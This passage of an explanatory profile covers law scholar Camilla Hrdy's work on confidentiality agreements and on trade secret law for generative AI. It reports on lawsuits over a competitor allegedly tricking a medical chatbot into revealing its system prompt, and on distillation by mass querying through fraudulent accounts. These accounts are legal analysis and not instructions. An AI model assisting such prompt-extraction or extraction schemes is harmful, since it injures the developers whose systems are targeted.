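Hrdy and Seaman wanted to know how common such terms were. Companies rarely publish their employment contracts, but they often attach them to complaints when they sue. Seaman had already collected contracts for a study of noncompetes, using federal cases filed under the DTSA in its first year (May 2016 to May 2017). After removing deals between businesses, he and Hrdy had 446 confidentiality agreements, 93 percent of them with employees and the rest with independent contractors. Law students coded the terms of each agreement, and Hrdy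 or Seaman checked every decision.

| Term | Share of the 446 agreements |
|---|---|
| Covers "confidential" information | 97% |
| Expressly covers trade secrets | 77% |
| Forbids use as well as disclosure | 88% |
| Excludes no category of information at all | about 40% |
| Excludes general knowledge, skill and experience | 4% |
| Allows disclosure required by law | 22% |
| Has no time limit | 93% |
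| Provides for an injunction | 79% |
| Lets the employer recover attorney's fees | 48% |

Only two of the confidentiality agreements had a geographic limit. By contrast, 86 percent of the noncompetes in Seaman's earlier study lasted two years or less. Hrdy and Seaman concluded that an employer could get around the limits on noncompetes by writing a broad enough confidentiality agreement. A worker who cannot use what everyone in the industry knows, or the skills he has learned, will struggle to take another job in the same field.

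The sample is not representative of all American workplaces. Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge that employers with unusually broad contracts may be more likely to sue, and that disputes sent to arbitration would not appear. Since Seaman first gathered the contracts to study noncompetes, the sample may also over-represent employers that restrict their workers in several ways. The figures don't measure how many people stayed in a job because of their contracts. The 4 percent figure needs particular care because some courts enforce agreements that don't exclude general skills, as long as the employer isn't using them to restrict those skills.

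Hrdy and Seaman would reverse the starting point by having courts presume that an employment agreement reaching beyond trade secrets is unenforceable. To enforce it, the employer would have to prove that the information is actually secret, meaning neither public nor generally known in the industry, and that the agreement doesn't keep workers from using their general knowledge, skill and experience. The duty of confidentiality would end when the information became public. They don't ask for a fixed time limit, because some information stays secret for decades.

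This is more generous to employers than it first appears, because a contract could still cover outdated information with no independent economic value. The engineer with the shelved battery might therefore still have to rely on the public policy argument.

In January 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had proposed a national ban on noncompetes, including confidentiality agreements so broad that they had the same effect. John Marsh, a practising lawyer, complained that the agency gave no guidance on what was too broad. Hrdy and Seaman thought existing court decisions could provide that guidance, and submitted their article to the agency as a comment that April. The FTC cited the article in its final rule of 23 April 2024, according to RIIPL, Hrdy's institute at Rutgers.

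The rule never took effect. A federal court in Texas blocked it for the parties to a lawsuit in July 2024 and set it aside nationwide in August, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. Hrdy and Seaman had expected a legal challenge and addressed their proposal mainly to state courts and legislatures, which can act without the FTC. Many states had already restricted noncompetes when Charles Sullivan reviewed the article for Jotwell in October 2023. In a student note, *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket*, Lanza (2026) cites the article and argues that courts could enforce fewer confidentiality agreements without endangering firms' most valuable information, because other laws largely protect it.

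### Information that anyone could find

Hrdy's latest articles on these limits concern information that outsiders could discover for themselves. Information is not a trade secret if it is "readily ascertainable", meaning easy to find out by lawful means. This rule excludes a method that a competitor could quickly work out from a trade journal or a product in a shop, even if the defendant got it from a former employer. Graves (2025) found that courts often overlook this rule in complex technology cases and confuse it with reverse engineering. Hrdy takes up the subject in "The Readily-Ascertainable Bar: Then and Now" (2026), written for the Missouri symposium on the DTSA.

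She and Seaman had been more cautious about applying the same rule to contracts. They thought an employer should sometimes be able to enforce an employee's promise of confidentiality even if a rival could easily reverse engineer the information, especially if it was expensive to develop.

"Trade Secret Law's On-Sale Bar" (2026), for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, is named after a rule of patent law. In the United States, inventors who put an invention on sale more than a year before applying for a patent generally lose the right to patent it. Selling a product can also end trade secret protection if buyers can readily learn the secret by examining the product.

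Hrdy had already connected patent and trade secret law in "The Trade Secrecy Standard for Patent Prior Art" (2021), written with Sharon Sandeen. They proposed using trade secret law's test for secrecy to help decide which earlier knowledge counts as prior art against a patent application. The *American University Law Review* chose the article as the featured patent article for its annual issue on the Federal Circuit.

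## How does she apply trade secret law to generative AI?

Hrdy thinks trade secret law can handle generative AI largely as it handled ordinary software, and that the law's main fault is giving companies too much protection. In an October 2024 talk at Hofstra University, she denied that generative AI had put the field "in crisis". According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, she described a "classic overprotection story", in which companies combine secrecy with contracts to protect technology long after outsiders have learned how it works.

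### From machine inventors to ChatGPT

She began writing about machines and intellectual property on the blog. In November 2017 she reviewed a paper by Ryan Abbott, who also co-wrote the article on taxing robots. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Abbott thought that judging obviousness by a person's skill would allow too many patents once computers did the inventing. If IBM's Watson found a drug by testing combinations faster than any chemist could, the drug would look inventive even though similar machines could easily have found it. He wanted courts to ask whether the average machine in the field could have reproduced the invention.

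In her 2017 post on Written Description, Hrdy called this test fascinating but doubted that courts needed it, because they could already ask what an ordinary researcher with ordinary machines would have found obvious. She also predicted that, although inventors might get fewer patents under the test, they might disclose less in each, because a machine might need less explanation than a human reader. Abbott answered the worry that nothing would be patentable by saying that businesses can succeed without patents. Hrdy found this unsatisfying because it would be an argument against having a costly patent system at all.

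In May 2019 she posted about Jeanne Fromer's work on how machines keep secrets. In *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, Fromer (2019) compared computers to the workers in Roald Dahl's chocolate factory, who keep Willy Wonka's secrets inside its walls.

In 2023 Hrdy asked a panel at a trade secret conference at Georgetown whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several panellists laughed. The AI experts she consulted also thought it wouldn't happen. Devin Owens, an Akron student with a background in computer science and patent law, told her that someone could do it by putting a huge number of questions to a model and training a new one on the answers. Owens wrote a student note arguing that AI models are so vulnerable to this that nobody can really own them. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, a guest post on Patently-O in March 2025, Hrdy credited Owens and wrote that at least partial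 reverse engineering now seemed clearly possible.

Hrdy's résumé lists nine presentations of her main article on the subject between January 2024 and November 2025. In September 2025 she also spoke at the US Patent Office with Ken Corsello, IBM's trade secret counsel, who explained model weights (Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, 2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers.

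### Selling a product and keeping it secret

Hrdy's main article on this subject, "Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too" (2025), is about closed-source models, which the public can use but whose code, training data and internal parameters the developer withholds. She thinks the developer may be able to protect its algorithms, code, training data, system architecture, and training and fine-tuning methods as trade secrets.

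She uses traditional software as the precedent. Companies have sold programs to the public while keeping the source code secret, because customers receive a compiled version that is hard to translate back into source code. Courts have accepted that the code remains a trade secret even after the program is widely distributed. A chatbot's developer reveals even less, since customers usually send their questions to the company's computers and never receive a copy of the model.

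In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), she said that weights and system prompts could "potentially" qualify as trade secrets too. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives its model on how to respond to users. She also explained why companies would often choose secrecy over patents. The Patent Office can publish an application after 18 months, and it may reject AI inventions as abstract ideas. Even a granted patent may be of little use. Corsello had pointed out to her that if an algorithm is hard enough to discover that it qualifies as a trade secret, its owner will also struggle to discover that a rival is using it.

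Developers also protect themselves through terms of use, the standard contract that users accept without negotiation. OpenAI's terms restrict reverse engineering. They also limit the use of its product to build a competing one, and Hrdy regards these limits as noncompete provisions. A customer who breaks the terms may have to pay damages for breach of contract.

Hrdy worries that a breach of a chatbot's terms of use could become trade secret misappropriation, which carries harsher remedies and reaches more defendants. Some courts in software cases have held that a person who knowingly violates terms of use to get information has acquired it by improper means, and judges might apply that rule to AI. Suppose a customer studies a chatbot in breach of its terms and sells what he learns to a start-up that never used the chatbot. The start-up has broken no contract, but it could be liable under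 trade secret law if it knew or had reason to know how the customer got the information.

### Does federal law protect reverse engineering?

Hrdy's solution is federal preemption. The DTSA's definition of improper means excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". She argues that a state can't treat reverse engineering as misappropriation just because a company's standard terms forbid it. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, she concludes that reverse engineering a publicly distributed model is not misappropriation, even if the terms prohibit it. She does not claim that the terms are therefore unenforceable as a contract.

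The main obstacle to Hrdy's argument is section 1838 of the DTSA, which bars courts from reading the Act to "preempt or displace any other remedies" that state law provides for the misappropriation of a trade secret. The natural reading is that Congress added a federal claim and left the state claims alone, even where they favour owners more. To accept Hrdy's argument, a judge would have to read the clause more narrowly, as preserving state remedies for misappropriation without letting states decide that reverse engineering counts as misappropriation. That reading is possible, but nothing in the clause ties "misappropriation" to the federal definition, and nearly every state already had its own definition when Congress passed the Act in 2016.

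Patent law may be a safer route to the same result, because section 1838 limits only the effect of the trade secret statute. In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to protect trade secrets partly because rivals remained free to reverse engineer. In *Bonito Boats* (1989), it struck down a Florida law that banned a cheap way of copying boat hulls. A developer would answer that terms of use, unlike Florida's law, bind only the people who accept them. But this answer is weaker once trade secret law extends liability to people who never accepted the terms.

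Preemption also helps only against state claims. If a company sues under the DTSA, which already has an exception for reverse engineering, the parties will argue about whether the exception covers the defendant's conduct. The company might say that a customer who accepts the terms while planning to break them never had lawful access to the product.

Hrdy also thinks the combination of secrecy and contract matters to governments and others who want to know how AI systems work. Her encyclopedia entry, *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence* (Hrdy, 2025), lists this conflict with transparency among the field's main issues. If she is right about preemption, an outside researcher who reverse engineers a chatbot would not face a trade secret claim for doing so. The researcher could still face a contract claim or lose their account, and the developer would not have to disclose anything.

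### DeepSeek and distillation

In early 2025 OpenAI alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used ChatGPT "inappropriately" to develop a competing model. The alleged method was distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Hrdy distinguishes distillation from a model extraction attack, a more aggressive attempt to replicate everything a model does. She admits that the line is thin and that some sources treat distillation as a form of model stealing.

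In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025), Hrdy predicted that courts might treat distillation as both a breach of OpenAI's terms and misappropriation. DeepSeek said it had developed its model independently, but Hrdy thought trade secret law could offer a way to hold it liable if that was untrue. She based her prediction on software cases about data scraping, the automated collection of information from websites. The prediction is in tension with her view that terms of use should not turn reverse engineering into misappropriation.

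The dispute has since grown, as trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler describes in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Elon Musk then admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

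Tishler cites Hrdy for the point that weights and training methods can be trade secrets. Hrdy thinks it is harder to say whether a model's answers can be, since the company shows them to any customer who asks. Her best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. It reasoned that Compulife had allowed the public to take only as many quotes as a human could.

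Tishler can easily see a court applying *Compulife* to distillation. Both involve copying on a large scale, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to what is copied. In *Compulife*, a bot rebuilt part of a secret database by collecting quotes. A chatbot composes its answers on request, so a rival who collects millions of them has not necessarily obtained any of the developer's secret weights or training data.

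### OpenEvidence's "crown jewel"

The first lawsuit to raise Hrdy's question directly was about a system prompt. OpenEvidence, which has no connection with OpenAI, offers a chatbot that answers medical questions. Members of the public could ask two questions a week, and licensed medical professionals could ask as many as they liked. On 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway used someone else's medical identification number to pose as a professional, then used misleading prompts to make the model reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence called the prompt its "crown jewel". It sued for breach of contract and under the DTSA and federal computer access and copyright laws.

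Hrdy predicted that the trade secret claim would "at least initially" look very strong to the court. The alleged impersonation and the breach of the terms of use counted against Pathway, and commentators often describe such prompts as hacking. *Compulife* also suggested that a judge might regard the method itself as improper.

She was less sure that OpenEvidence had a trade secret. The prompt might be readily ascertainable if a few well-chosen questions could reveal it. It might also lack independent economic value, the requirement she had asked judges in 2022 to take more seriously. OpenEvidence also had to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret after releasing the product to the public.

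OpenEvidence suggested that its terms of use put users under a duty of confidentiality. Hrdy disagreed, because a mass-market contract that nobody negotiates is unlikely to create such a duty in trade secret law. OpenEvidence would therefore have to prove improper means. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), she said that when a company releases an AI product and relies on a clause against reverse engineering, information that is still easy to find out "shouldn't really be a trade secret".

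A court could rule for OpenEvidence without rejecting Hrdy's view of the law. Pathway allegedly lied to get unlimited access, so a judge could find that it had not lawfully obtained the product it reverse engineered. A case against a doctor who used her own licence number and asked the same questions would be a better test of Hrdy's view. On that view, the doctor might have broken the contract, but the breach alone would not make her liable for misappropriation. Fabio Marino, a trade secret litigator, also told Bloomberg Law that it would be difficult to bring such a claim against someone with legitimate access.

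James Grimmelmann of Cornell said people compete to be the first to extract a new model's system prompt, and that OpenEvidence's claims of damage seemed exaggerated. He described system prompts as "a really thin layer of instructions" on top of an existing model. OpenEvidence's lead counsel, Stephen Broome, called prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" on AI systems, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its app was older than OpenEvidence's product, and accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences.

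The court never decided who was right. Doximity, which OpenEvidence had sued over similar allegations in June, bought Pathway that summer. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October without prejudice, so it may bring the claims again, and said it would pursue them in another of its suits, Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported. Doximity had asked the judge in September to dismiss the case against it. In November, two of OpenEvidence's rivals accused it of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concluded that the Pathway case had left the key issues unanswered for now.

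### Secrets that users share with chatbots

*Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* also considers companies that only use AI, whose employees may carelessly type trade secrets into a chatbot, which might then pass them on to competitors. Hrdy argued that this risk slightly raises the bar for keeping a trade secret, and expected companies to adapt as they had to the internet. After reports that employees at Samsung and elsewhere had entered confidential information into chatbots, many companies banned public tools and bought private versions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026).

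A user may also suspect the AI company itself of taking a secret. In October 2025 Hrdy wrote on Written Description that OpenAI would not rightfully own a secret it took from a user, but that the user would find it very hard to sue. OpenAI promises confidentiality to business customers with enterprise licences, but not in its ordinary terms.

In January 2026 a California judge rejected a claim of this kind in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. The plaintiff had used ChatGPT to develop her "frameworks" and later claimed them as trade secrets. The judge relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court case that Hrdy had discussed with Morten. Under that case, owners lose a secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) explains that because the plaintiff had disclosed her frameworks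 voluntarily, it did not matter whether OpenAI's terms bound her as a contract.

*Trinidad* supports Hrdy's warning, but the plaintiff chose to share her own ideas, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a careless employee discloses an employer's secret. If the employee ignored a ban on public chatbots, the employer could argue that the ban was a reasonable measure to protect the secret.

Hrdy also points out that AI can produce new trade secrets. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act, and copyright law also requires a human creator. Trade secret law has no such requirement, so a company could protect a manufacturing process that an AI system devised on its own.

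The process would still have to meet the other tests, and AI may make them harder to pass. If a competitor can get the same process by asking a public chatbot, it is probably readily ascertainable. Avery Williams, a litigator, told Bloomberg Law that something a person could produce at home with Claude would be hard to protect, but the work of a research team with its own specially adapted model would be "a totally different story".

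### Do jurors punish the use of AI?

Someone who uses AI to find another company's secret may be more likely to lose in court. Hrdy, Joseph Avery of the University of Miami and Michael Schuster of the University of Georgia tested this in "The AI Penalty in Trade Secret Law", forthcoming in the *Stanford Journal of Law, Economics & Business*. They started from the distinction in *Compulife* between a bot and a person doing the same thing by hand.

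They gave survey respondents one of two versions of a dispute. In one, a competitor used AI to extract trade secrets from the plaintiff's website. In the other, a team of workers did so manually. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law reports that 73.3 percent of respondents in the AI group would have held the competitor liable, compared with 60.3 percent in the human group, a statistically significant difference. The results also suggested that jurors might award higher damages when the defendant used AI.

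Hrdy, Avery and Schuster trace the penalty to the vagueness of "improper means". Judges tell jurors to consider commercial morality and whether the owner could have foreseen and prevented what the defendant did. Jurors may expect a company to guard against people copying from its website, but not against a new AI tool. Jurors would have less room for this bias in a patent case, which doesn't usually depend on whether the defendant behaved badly.

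In the human group, three in five respondents would have imposed liability for manual copying, which the judges in *Compulife* thought was unlikely ever to be improper. Most of the support for liability therefore did not depend on the use of AI.

Practising lawyers questioned how well the finding would apply in court. In Foley & Lardner's *Nikhil Pradhan Explores Jury Perceptions of AI in Trade Secret Disputes*, Pradhan doubted that the effect of the AI label could be separated so clearly from other factors. He suggested that respondents might dislike automation in general, or infer bad intent from large-scale copying. The comparison between AI and human workers cannot rule out a general dislike of automation, though a third version with an ordinary computer program would help test that explanation. Jessica Kaempf, in Fenwick's *Can Jurors' 'Anti-AI Bias' Affect Trade Secret Litigation?*,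 expected the bias to vary with jurors' familiarity with technology and perhaps to fade as AI becomes normal.

David Almeling, another trade secret lawyer, defended the vague standard. In O'Melveny's *Will Jurors Penalize AI?* (2026), he called its flexibility a "core tenet and benefit" of trade secret law, because ideas of what is improper have changed with technology. Hrdy finds the definition "extremely open-ended". According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, she told Law360 that the study meant courts and juries might well frown on AI use while the technology is new, not "that AI use will always be seen as improper".
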